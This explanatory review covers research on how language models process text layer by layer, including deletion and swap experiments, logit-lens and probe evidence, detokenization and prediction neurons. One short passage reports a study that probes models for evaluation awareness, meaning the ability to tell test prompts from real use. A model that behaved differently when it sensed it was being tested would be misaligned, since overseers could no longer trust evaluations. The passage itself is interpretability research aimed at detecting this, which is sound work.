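# Shared processing stages and intrinsic dimension profiles across the layers of language models of different sizes

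## Layers, depth and the tools for reading a model's internal states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. The text passes through a stack of layers that have the same design but different learned weights. The largest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. Researchers disagree about how the work is divided among them. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes that models of different sizes and families go through the same four stages in the same order. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measures the geometry of the internal states and finds a stretch of layers, usually before or around the middle, where the states vary in more independent ways than anywhere else.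 It argues that abstract representations of the text form there. An older, rival view is that each layer slightly improves a running guess, without any distinct stages.

### One sentence through a model

All the models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT series, which process text from left to right and predict what comes next. If the input is the unfinished sentence "The shenanigans on the river bank upset the", a tokenizer first splits it into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2's has 50,257 entries). Common words such as "river" are usually single tokens. A rare word like "shenanigans" is split into several, perhaps "shen", "an" and "igans", none of which carries the meaning of the whole word.

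A lookup table, the embedding, then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The length of the list is the model's hidden width, which is 1,600 for the largest GPT-2 and 4,096 for Llama-3-8B. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. After any layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

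Each layer makes two kinds of addition. The first comes from its attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head can copy something from the stream of "river" into the stream of "bank", which is enough to rule out the financial sense of "bank". Attention in these models only carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so "river" gets nothing from "bank", and only the final "the" can draw on the entire sentence. This is why Cheng and colleagues use the last token's vector to represent a whole text.

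The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each token separately. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times the hidden width, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. Writing x for a token's vector as it enters the layer, and leaving out some rescaling, the layer computes:

x′ = x + Attention(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

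Here the attention term also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens. The Pythia models, which are often studied in this literature, compute both terms from the same x and add them together. In either design, a layer's state is the residual stream after both additions.

After the final layer, the output matrix converts the last token's vector into one score for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the example, "neighbours" should get a high probability and "of" a low one. The vectors at earlier layers have the same number of components as the final one, so a researcher can also apply the output matrix to them.

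### Relative depth

Layer 12 is the top of the smallest GPT-2 and only a quarter of the way up the largest. To compare models of different heights, researchers therefore use relative depth, a layer's number divided by the number of layers in its model. Layer 12 of 24 sits at 0.5, and so does layer 24 of 48. (Some researchers count layers from 0, which moves a value in a 24-layer model by about 0.04.)

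The GPT-2 layer counts below come from Lad and colleagues. The Pythia counts come from *Pythia*, by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), who trained all the models on the same data in the same order so that others could study the effect of size. The two SmolLM2 models appear in *When More Becomes Less* (2026). Sizes are in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters, which are the model's learned weights.

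| Model | Size | Layers | Layer at relative depth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 124M | 12 | 6 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 12 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 18 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 24 |
| Pythia | 410M | 24 | 12 |
| Pythia | 1.0B | 16 | 8 |
| Pythia | 1.4B | 24 | 12 |
| Pythia | 2.8B | 32 | 16 |
| Pythia | 6.9B | 32 | 16 |
| Pythia | 12B | 36 | 18 |
| SmolLM2 | 360M | 32 | 16 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7B | 24 | 12 |

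A language model can grow by adding layers or by getting wider, so larger models are not always deeper. Larger GPT-2 models do have more layers, but Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B both have 24, and the hidden width doubles from 1,024 to 2,048. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. Some larger models have fewer layers than smaller ones in the same family. Pythia 1.0B has eight fewer than Pythia 410M, and SmolLM2 also includes a larger model that is shallower than a smaller one. Depth can also differ between models of similar size, as GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers as Pythia 1.4B.

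Relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers, is a convenient way to plot models with different layer counts on one axis. But it assumes that a process takes up the same fraction of the layers in every model, and that assumption needs its own evidence. Suppose a process always took the first three layers. It would end at relative depth 0.25 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and at 0.06 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. If it instead always took the first quarter of the layers, it would end at layer 3 in GPT-2 Small and layer 12 in GPT-2 XL. Distinguishing these possibilities requires models with different layer counts, so comparing Pythia 2.8B with Pythia 6.9B would not help, since both have 32 layers.

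### Probes and the logit lens

A layer's state is a few thousand numbers, and the most common way to find out what they encode is a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image networks. The researcher runs labelled examples through a frozen model, records the states at one layer, trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from them and tests it on fresh examples. Repeating this at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word had the same sense in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell.

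A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, so a high score means the information is there in an easily readable form. A score that falls in later layers is harder to interpret, because those layers may have lost the information or may hold it in a form that no weighted sum can pick out.

High probe scores can also mislead, because even untrained layers can make a probe more accurate. Alain and Bengio found that passing images of handwritten digits through the untrained layers of a small network cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A probe score therefore needs a baseline. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises the more basic problem that the probe and the model are trained separately. If a probe recovers parts of speech from layer 10, that shows the layer contains information about parts of speech, but not that the model uses this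 information to predict anything. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the states themselves.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the final output matrix to a state from partway up the stack, skipping the remaining layers. For example, at layer 24 of 48, the top candidate at the last "the" of the example sentence might already be "neighbours", or it might be a word unrelated to the sentence.

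The second outcome could mean that no prediction has formed yet, or that one has formed in coordinates that differ from those of the last layer, so the output matrix decodes it incorrectly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) supports the second explanation. It reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for the BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, and that even where the lens seems to work, features may be represented differently from layer to layer. It is therefore safest to treat logit-lens curves as evidence of when the output matrix can decode a prediction, which could be later than when the prediction forms.

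### Entropy, KL divergence and CKA

The logit lens produces a full probability distribution at each layer, tens of thousands of numbers long, and two summary scores make it manageable. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain token gives 0. The maximum for GPT-2 is about 15.6 bits, reached when all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary are equally likely.

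Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

If the final layer gives "neighbours" a probability of one and a middle layer gives it one in eight, the KL divergence of the middle layer from the final one is 3 bits. A layer that gives nearly all its probability to "river" has an entropy close to zero but a very large divergence, because the final layer predicts a different token. Lad and colleagues also use KL divergence to measure how far deleting a layer or swapping two adjacent layers moves the model's output from that of the intact model.

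Both scores concern predictions. The states themselves are harder to compare because their individual coordinates have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason for the seventh coordinate in one model to match the seventh in another, and if the models have different hidden widths, their coordinates can't all be paired one to one.

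Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks, gets around this by comparing relationships between texts. Run the same texts through both layers. Within each layer, compute how similar every pair of texts is, then check whether the two tables of similarities agree. If sentences about rivers cluster together and away from sentences about money in both layers, CKA is high, even when one layer has 1,024 coordinates and the other 4,096. In the linear version, X and Y hold the two layers' states, one row per text, with each column shifted to average zero:

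CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if we rotate a layer's states or multiply them all by a constant.

Kornblith and colleagues chose not to make CKA ignore every reversible stretching or skewing of the states, which some earlier measures did. They proved that any measure with this property generally cannot tell one representation from another once a layer has at least as many coordinates as there are examples. At a hidden width of 4,096, such a measure would need more than 4,096 examples, which would rule out many experiments. CKA has a milder problem, which is that its ordinary estimate is too high when samples are small. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains this inflation. An unbiased version removes it, so that a value near zero means no more agreement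 than chance would produce. Lad and colleagues, who worked with batches of 128 texts, used the unbiased version.

### Intrinsic dimension and the open questions

An object's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. A curved wire hanging in a three-dimensional room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire from one end is enough to locate any point on it. A crumpled sheet of paper in the same room has an intrinsic dimension of two.

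A language model's possible internal states form a space with as many dimensions as the model's hidden width. Each text contributes one point, and thousands of texts form a cloud. The intrinsic dimension (ID) of the cloud is the number of independent directions a point can move in while staying within it. Cheng and colleagues found values on the order of ten in spaces of 4,096 dimensions. An ID profile plots these estimates against layer, and the ID peak is the run of layers around the profile's first main maximum.

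The first of three questions is whether the stages are real. Lad and colleagues name four (detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening) but concede that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may share a layer. Someone who favors gradual refinement could accept most of their curves and still deny that the layers form separate stages. The answer depends largely on whether methods as different as probes, the logit lens and CKA show the changes at the same depth.

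Cheng and colleagues found that the peak in intrinsic dimension roughly marks the point where probes for grammar and meaning begin to do well, and they interpret it as the sign of a first full abstraction of the input. The fact that both happen at similar layers does not by itself show that one explains the other. Their interpretation also depends on the height of the peak being a property of the model rather than of the measurement method.

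The third question is whether stages and peaks stay in the same place as models grow. Cheng and colleagues' main comparison doesn't test this, because all five models have 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096, although they also found a peak in a smaller and a larger Pythia. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) covered 58 models from 70M to 72B parameters and found higher dimension in the middle third of the layers than towards the ends in 76% of them. Many of the exceptions were small models, with 1.7B parameters or fewer. But Kim measured activity inside the MLPs and used PCA, which counts straight directions. A wire that bends in every direction is one-dimensional, for example, but PCA would count three dimensions. The survey is therefore relevant evidence about a related quantity, but its numbers do not transfer to Cheng and colleagues'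 profiles.

The relative depth at which a probe works best can change with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that separates test prompts from ordinary use. In the Qwen 2.5 family, its best layer sits at a relative depth of about 0.96 in the 1.5B and 3B models, but at 0.02 to 0.03 in the 14B and 32B models. This result covers only one distinction, and two models outside the Qwen and Gemma families showed no such shift. Still, it means researchers have to demonstrate that relative depth is constant for each property they study.

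## The case for shared stages: from tokens to features

Lad and colleagues arrived at their four stages by deleting single layers from models or swapping neighbouring ones. The models still predicted fairly well after changes to the middle layers, but badly after changes to the first ones. Lad and colleagues proposed that layers at different depths do different kinds of work, and looked for signs of each kind in attention patterns, probes and the logit lens.

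Their first version covered eight models and called the stages universal. The claim is more modest in the version that appeared at the NeurIPS conference, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025). There they dropped the word "universal" from the abstract and called their account a hypothesis, where a preprint of the same text had "framework". They also renamed the fourth stage, from residual sharpening to residual calibration, without changing what it is supposed to do. The table gives the four stages and the main signs that go with them. (Prediction neurons are MLP units that raise the scores of particular next tokens, and suppression neurons lower them.)

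| Stage | Proposed work | Signs at that depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detokenization | Use nearby context to turn raw tokens into words, names and other whole units | Deleting a layer does severe damage; attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| 2. Feature engineering | Build up features of the entity and the task, a little in each layer | Probes for word meaning improve; the logit lens still spreads its probability widely; deleting a layer does little damage |
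| 3. Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into plausible next tokens | Prediction neurons are common |
| 4. Residual sharpening (later "residual calibration") | Suppress irrelevant features and settle the final probabilities | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLPs make their largest additions to the residual stream |

These are averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues acknowledge that a model may process individual tokens differently. For example, it has to combine the tokens that make up "shenanigans", but not "river", which is a single token.

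### Deleting and swapping layers

The later experiments used 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues ran each model on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then repeated the run once for each layer, changing that layer without retraining the model afterwards.

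Deletion here means zero ablation. The researchers set everything a layer would add to zero, so the residual stream passes to the next layer unchanged. A swap keeps both layers but reverses their order. If f stands for what one layer adds and g for what the next one adds, a token's vector x comes out of the pair as follows:

Intact: x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

First of the two deleted: x + g(x)

Swapped: x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

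Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both of their additions in the sum and only slightly changes each layer's input. If neither layer depends much on what the other adds, the result is close to the original. Deleting a layer removes its addition and also changes the input to every later layer. Swaps should therefore do less harm than deletions, as they did in the experiments.

Lad and colleagues report that the altered models retained 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which is how often the most probable token is the correct one. If an intact model got 50 tokens out of 100 right, an altered one would still get about 36 to 48. That range can only describe changes to interior layers, because changing the first layer was catastrophic and the final layers were also sensitive. Results were similar on three standard benchmarks: HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), ARC-Easy (school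 science questions) and LAMBADA (guessing the last word of a passage). Scores collapsed when the first or last layer was changed and held up well when the change was in between.

This is good evidence that the model depends more on some individual layers than on others, but it's weaker evidence about what those layers do. Zero ablation gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information. A model can also tolerate the loss of a middle layer for reasons unrelated to stages, such as a residual design that adds up many partly redundant contributions.

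### Why deletion is hard to compare across sizes

Deleting one layer removes about 8% of the layers in GPT-2 Small, which has 12, and about 2% in GPT-2 XL, which has 48. Lad and colleagues stated in the abstract of their first version that models with more layers are more robust, but some of that robustness could come from removing a smaller share of the model. The published abstract no longer includes the claim.

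A fairer test would remove the same fraction of layers from each model, for example one layer from GPT-2 Small and a block of four from GPT-2 XL. Another option is to compare models with the same number of layers. GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1.4B all have 24, so deleting one layer removes the same fraction of each, and any difference in robustness must come from something else, such as width or training.

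The shape of the damage curve is easier to trust than its height, because it compares layers within one model. In models of every size, deleting the first layer does the most damage. That layer ends at relative depth 0.08 in a 12-layer model and 0.02 in a 48-layer model, so the most dramatic sign of stage one seems to follow layer number rather than relative depth. The single-layer deletions don't show whether the rest of the stage takes up more layers as models get deeper.

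### How the pieces of a word come together

The word "detokenization" is older than the four-stage hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues used it in 2022 to describe neurons in the early layers of models they had trained. Many of these neurons responded to words that the tokenizer had split. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) give one of their examples, "Libertarian", which the tokenizer split into "Libert" and "arian". Elhage and colleagues regarded the finding as preliminary.

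Joining the pieces of a word has to start with attention, because the MLP handles each token separately. Lad and colleagues found that early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens. They also pointed to subjoiner attention heads, which carry information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones.

A token could attend to the one before it for reasons other than joining the pieces of a word, so a comparison with ordinary words helps. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and measured how strongly the second token attended to the first in Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers. As a control, they measured how strongly single-token words attended to the preceding token. In the first two or three layers, attention was high in both cases but clearly higher within split words. It then fell by up to 90%, and in later layers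 the second token of a split word attended to the first less than ordinary words did to the token before them. This is roughly what one would expect if the early layers transfer the relevant information from the first token to the second, so that attending to the first token later adds little.

Kamoda and colleagues found part of the mechanism without running any text through a model at all. They worked on the first attention layer of GPT-2 Small, where the input has a simple form. It is a token embedding e plus a position embedding p (a learned vector for each place in the text), divided by a rescaling factor σ. A head's raw score for attending from token i to an earlier token j is

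s = xᵢ W xⱼᵀ + b xⱼᵀ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the two inputs, and W and b combine the weights the head uses for matching tokens. Putting in x = (e + p)/σ and multiplying out gives six terms. Three of them matter most for detokenization:

- eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ depends on which two tokens are involved.
- pᵢ W pⱼᵀ / σᵢσⱼ depends on their two positions.
- b pⱼᵀ / σⱼ depends on the position of the earlier token.

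(The rescaling factors depend a little on both token and position, so the separation isn't perfect.)

The token term can be computed for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. For the current token "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens" when followed by "iens". For "Jackson", its top candidates include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

To test whether this holds beyond selected examples, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's token scores predict which tokens come before a given token in a large collection of web text. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for uninformative scores and 1 for perfect ones. Head 7 reached 0.88, head 11 0.81 and head 6 0.79. Head 1 reached only 0.40 because it favors earlier copies of the same token, which doesn't help join "sap" to "iens".

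Of the two position terms, one rises steadily towards the current token and the other rises and falls like a wave, but their sum concentrates attention on the nearest tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues tested this on real text, head 7 behaved as predicted from the weights, but head 1 did not, because its token term outweighs the effect of position. A head like head 7 therefore attends to nearby tokens that often come just before the current one, which is a sensible way to find the rest of a split word.

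The same attention pattern would also help find the first name of a person called Jackson, so a high score does not prove that the head has found a single word. A word that is already whole needs no joining, so something should turn the pattern off for such words, but Kamoda and colleagues note that their analysis does not show what. The method is also hard to apply to newer models, because many build position into attention differently and some omit the bias term b.

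### Whether the first layer depends on context

In the later version of their paper, Lad and colleagues suggest that losing the first layer is so damaging because its computation depends only on the current token. In the first version, they attributed this dependence on the current token only to the first MLP in the Pythia models.

The output of Pythia's first MLP can't depend on any other token, because attention and the MLP work in parallel from the same input, which at the first layer is the embedding of one token. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention, so its input already includes information from earlier tokens. In both designs the layer also includes attention, which Kamoda and colleagues show draws on context in the first layer of GPT-2. A first layer that depended only on the current token could not detokenize.

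The difference affects how to interpret the deletion result. If the first MLP extends the embedding table, it gives each token a richer starting vector regardless of its neighbours. Later layers that rely on this vector would fail without it, even on text made up only of single-token words. So the severe damage from deleting the first layer doesn't, on its own, show that the layer joins tokens into words. A more direct test would compare the damage on words split into several tokens with the damage on single-token words.

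### Recovering whole words from the last piece

Better evidence for detokenization comes from a model's hidden states. If the model joins the pieces of "shenanigans", the hidden state of the word's last token should come to represent the whole word.

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether states distinguish words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words that Llama2's tokenizer splits and made nonwords by shuffling the pieces, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. For each layer, they classified the last token's state by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was near chance in the earliest layers, climbed between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

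Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the states only reflect which pieces commonly occur together. They repeated the test on the second-to-last piece of words with three or more pieces, where the sequence is familiar but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%, so most of the signal depends on having the complete word.

To test whether a model's internal states identify the specific word, and don't just distinguish words from nonwords, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split words that are normally a single token (such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts"). They then looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the last piece's state. They used a version of the logit lens that compares states with the input embeddings, because they wanted to identify the current word rather than the next one. At around layer 15, the closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. With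 typos instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues used a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word, and put the state of the word's last piece where the word would go. Given states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B wrote out all the pieces of the right word in 64% of cases, even though it had never received such vectors as input during training. For 22.6% of words, no layer's state worked. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stored representation of these words. The model may also handle some of them well with the information spread over several tokens, which this method would miss.

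The MLPs seem to supply the stored word once attention has gathered the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", found the MLP additions that already decoded as the full word, and deleted them. The deletions affected only about 5% of layers, but the share of words the researchers could recover dropped from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of random MLP additions made almost no difference. The test is somewhat circular because they used the logit lens both to choose what to delete and to measure the result.

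Their next experiment avoids this problem by measuring what the model goes on to predict. They split the names of countries in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it gave correctly 88% of the time. Deleting random MLP additions lowered accuracy to 74%, and deleting the additions that decoded as the country's name lowered it to 41%. Retrieving a fact about a country therefore depends heavily on first assembling its name, which is the order the four-stage hypothesis proposes.

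Kaplan and colleagues also had the model use joined vectors in place of the pieces. They added vocabulary entries built from the recovered states to Llama2-7B, froze the existing weights, and trained two correction matrices for the new entries. On Wikipedia text, next-token accuracy was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the original model. Accuracy fell to 47.3% when they instead built the entries by averaging the embeddings of a word's pieces, which suggests that the joined state carries information the average lacks. The gap was much larger in Arabic, at 53.2% with joined states against 21.1% with averages.

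This evidence makes detokenization the best supported of the early stages, but it is unclear where it ends. Layers 5 to 7 of Llama2-7B lie at a relative depth of about 0.2, and layer 15 lies at almost 0.5. The two methods used different kinds of words and different readouts, which may explain the gap. Still, if artificially split words are easiest to identify halfway through the model, detokenization overlaps with a large part of what should be stage two. Kaplan and colleagues saw similar trends in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, but all four models have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether a small model needs as many layers for detokenization as a large one.

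### Feature engineering

According to the hypothesis, once the model has formed whole words, the next layers compute what those words mean in context. The main evidence is that accuracy on the word-in-context probe (the "river bank" test) peaks around the middle layers. Lad and colleagues found the same broad curve across model families and sizes.

Over the same early and middle layers, the logit lens gives distributions with high entropy. The states become more informative about word meaning while the prediction read from them remains vague. If each layer only improved a running guess at the next token, one might expect that guess to sharpen as the model's information about the text improved. Lad and colleagues take the mismatch as a sign that the model is building features it has not yet turned into a prediction.

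The logit lens provides the weakest evidence, because high entropy may only mean that the output matrix can't yet decode a prediction the model has already formed. The tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to avoid this problem, so a curve that stayed flat under it would be more convincing. The probe result is also limited, because it doesn't show that later layers use the information about word sense.

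The probe curves also don't show clearly where stage two starts. Word-sense accuracy climbs gradually from the early layers, where detokenization is supposed to happen. The word/nonword test of Kaplan and colleagues should belong to stage one, but its accuracy also peaks near the middle, at layer 13 of 32. That peak is a poor guide to order because accuracy stays high from about layer 6 to layer 20. The early rise is more informative, and it fits the idea that recognizing a word comes before much of the processing of its meaning. Confirming the order would require running both probes on the same model.

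In swap experiments on GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, Lad and colleagues compared what each component adds to the residual stream before and after a swap. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In the region they assign to stage two, when an MLP was moved one place earlier, its output resembled that of the MLP it replaced more than its own usual output. Neighbouring MLPs therefore seem able to carry out the next step of a shared task, with the step depending on the state they receive. This fits the description of feature engineering as repeated refinement and helps to explain why swaps in the middle layers do so little harm. It would also fit a model that refines its states gradually and has no stages.

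About halfway up both models, a moved MLP stops resembling the one it replaced, and its additions become nearly unrelated to those of its neighbours. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling. Halfway is around layer 12 in Pythia 1.4B and around layer 24 in GPT-2 XL, so this boundary, unlike the damage at the first layer, appears to follow relative depth. However, the comparison covers only two models with nearly the same number of parameters, so it tests a difference in depth, not size.

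## The case for shared stages: from features to a prediction

Lad and colleagues found that the entropy of the logit lens readings stays high until around the middle of the stack, where a moved MLP stops resembling its neighbours, and then falls steadily. In the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, the KL divergence from the final output also starts to fall near the midpoint. For the sentence about the river bank, the lens might spread its probability over thousands of tokens at relative depth 0.4 and put most of it on "neighbours", "residents" and "locals" at 0.7. Lad and colleagues interpret these changes as the start of prediction ensembling, their third stage.

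Their text contains a confusing sentence about these curves. It says that KL divergence is low throughout the early and middle layers, although the section that follows describes it as declining from the middle onwards. The divergence is measured against the final output, so it has to reach zero at the last layer, and a curve that starts low has little room to decline. High entropy also rules out a low divergence if the model ends up fairly confident. For a layer that gives all V tokens the same probability,

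KL = log₂V − H

where H is the entropy of the final distribution. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and a final entropy of 4 bits, the divergence would be 11.6 bits. The plots have vertical scales that run up to 8 for GPT-2 and Phi and up to 10 for Pythia, which a low curve wouldn't need. "Low" is almost certainly a slip for "high".

### Prediction and suppression neurons

The logit lens shows when a prediction becomes readable but not which components produce it. To find those components, Lad and colleagues looked at individual neurons, the entries in an MLP's expanded list. Each neuron has a fixed output vector w, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activity and adds to the residual stream. Multiplying w by the output matrix W_U gives one number per vocabulary entry, which is how much the neuron directly raises or lowers that token's score.

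Two statistics describe the shape of this list of effects. For each token, let z be its effect minus the average effect, divided by the standard deviation. Then:

skew = average of z³

kurtosis = average of z⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is high when a neuron affects a few tokens far more than the rest, and the sign of the skew shows whether it raises or lowers those few. Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but skew is positive in prediction neurons and negative in suppression neurons. The table shows three made-up neurons in a model with a vocabulary of 100 tokens.

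| Effect on the 100 tokens | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises four tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | 4.7 | 23 | Prediction |
| Lowers four tokens by 1, leaves the rest alone | −4.7 | 23 | Suppression |
| Raises 50 tokens by 1, lowers the other 50 by 1 | 0 | 1 | Neither |

Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint in all 16 models. According to the first version of the paper, their density peaks at a relative depth of about 0.85 and drops over roughly the last tenth of the layers, where suppression neurons outnumber them. In a 32-layer model, the peak would fall at about layer 27.

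The Phi models reach nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons in a layer, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2 and three to seven times that in Pythia. Phi models are also known for doing better than other models of their size, which may be related. Size and depth alone don't determine the density, since Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models even though it has the same number of parameters and layers as Phi-1.5.

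Phi-1's KL curve also falls less steeply than those of the other Phi models. This fits the idea that prediction neurons drive the fall, but the two measurements aren't independent, because the neuron classification and the logit lens both depend on the final output matrix. If the middle layers hold predictions in coordinates that this matrix can't decode, the lens won't detect them, and the classification won't identify the neurons that write them. Both curves would then change at the depth where the coordinates start to match, even if the model had begun predicting earlier.

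*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) provides some independent support for the location of these neurons. It counts them in ordinary models and in looped ones, which send the residual stream through the same block of layers several times. Many looped models end with a separate group of layers, the coda, that runs only once. Most of the prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the coda, though in one model, Ouro, they appear in the repeated block. So these neurons are usually near the output even when the model repeats earlier layers. However, the count uses the same classification, so it has the same limitation.

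### Many neurons voting on one ending

The word "ensembling" implies that many neurons contribute to the prediction and that their contributions add up. Lad and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL on the narrow task of predicting whether the token after 24 tokens of context would end in "-ing". Half the examples did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They recorded the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons just before that token, and trained linear probes on single neurons and on groups of the most accurate ones.

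Every group of neurons did better than any single neuron. Suppression neurons made the best individual probes, with accuracy close to the model's own, and groups of prediction neurons did better than the model's top prediction. A neuron that lowers the scores of "-ing" tokens whenever they would be wrong is as useful to a probe as one that raises them when they would be right.

The result shows that information about the ending is spread over several neurons, but not that the model combines them to make its prediction. A probe usually improves when it gets more inputs, and its training sets a new weight for each neuron, while the model's weights are fixed. The probe's advantage over the model is also less impressive because the probe was trained to answer one yes-or-no question, while the model was trained to choose among 50,257 tokens. A stronger test would switch off one neuron, then the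 whole group, and measure how much the probability of an "-ing" ending changes in each case.

Lad and colleagues did intervene on the model in another experiment. They ran each token's state twice through a block of five consecutive layers and varied the depth at which the block started. The repetition lowered the entropy of the output, as one would expect if the layers narrow down the candidates, because a second pass should narrow them further.

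But lower entropy does not necessarily mean a better prediction. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, softmax gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. If a second pass doubles the gap, the probabilities become 88% and 12%, and the entropy drops to 0.53 bits. The second pass makes the model more confident but adds no information about which token is right. Interpreting entropy therefore also requires a measure of accuracy, such as the HellaSwag scores that Lad and colleagues recorded for Qwen models with repeated blocks.

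### What happens in the last layers

The KL divergence keeps falling after a relative depth of about 0.9, even as the prediction neurons become less common, and in some Pythia models it falls faster. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that prediction ensembling is not the only process shaping the output, and propose that suppression neurons also contribute. The vectors that the MLPs add to the residual stream also grow longer with depth in all 16 models and are longest in the final layers. Their length measures how much the last MLPs write, but a long vector could promote a token, suppress one or cancel something an earlier layer added.

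They suggested that suppression neurons might delete features that are no longer needed, lower the scores of invalid tokens, and adjust confidence. These jobs would have different effects. Suppression can sharpen or flatten a distribution, depending on which tokens it lowers. Suppose the model gives "neighbours" a probability of 80% and two other tokens 10% each, for an entropy of 0.92 bits. If suppression halves the weight of the two weaker tokens, "neighbours" rises to 89% and the entropy falls to 0.61 bits. If it halves the weight of "neighbours" instead, that token falls to 67% and the entropy rises to 1.25 bits.

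Entropy sometimes rises in the final layers of Pythia models, which Lad and colleagues interpret as the model toning down predictions that had become too confident. The stage's original name, "residual sharpening", doesn't fit those models well. "Residual calibration" fits whether entropy rises or falls, but that also makes it harder to disprove. It would be more specific if calibration has its usual meaning, that answers given with 70% confidence should be right about 70% of the time.

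Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured calibration in this sense at every layer. They gave Phi-2, two Llama models and Mistral-7B multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to read an answer and a confidence from each layer. They grouped the answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If a model were 90% confident on every question and right on 60% of them, the error would be 0.3.

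On the humanities questions of MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, Phi-2's accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22, then climbed and levelled off at layer 26. Its calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28, as the model became overconfident, and fell between layers 28 and 31 while accuracy barely changed. Phi-2 has 32 layers, so this drop in calibration error begins close to the relative depth at which Lad and colleagues saw prediction neurons become less common.

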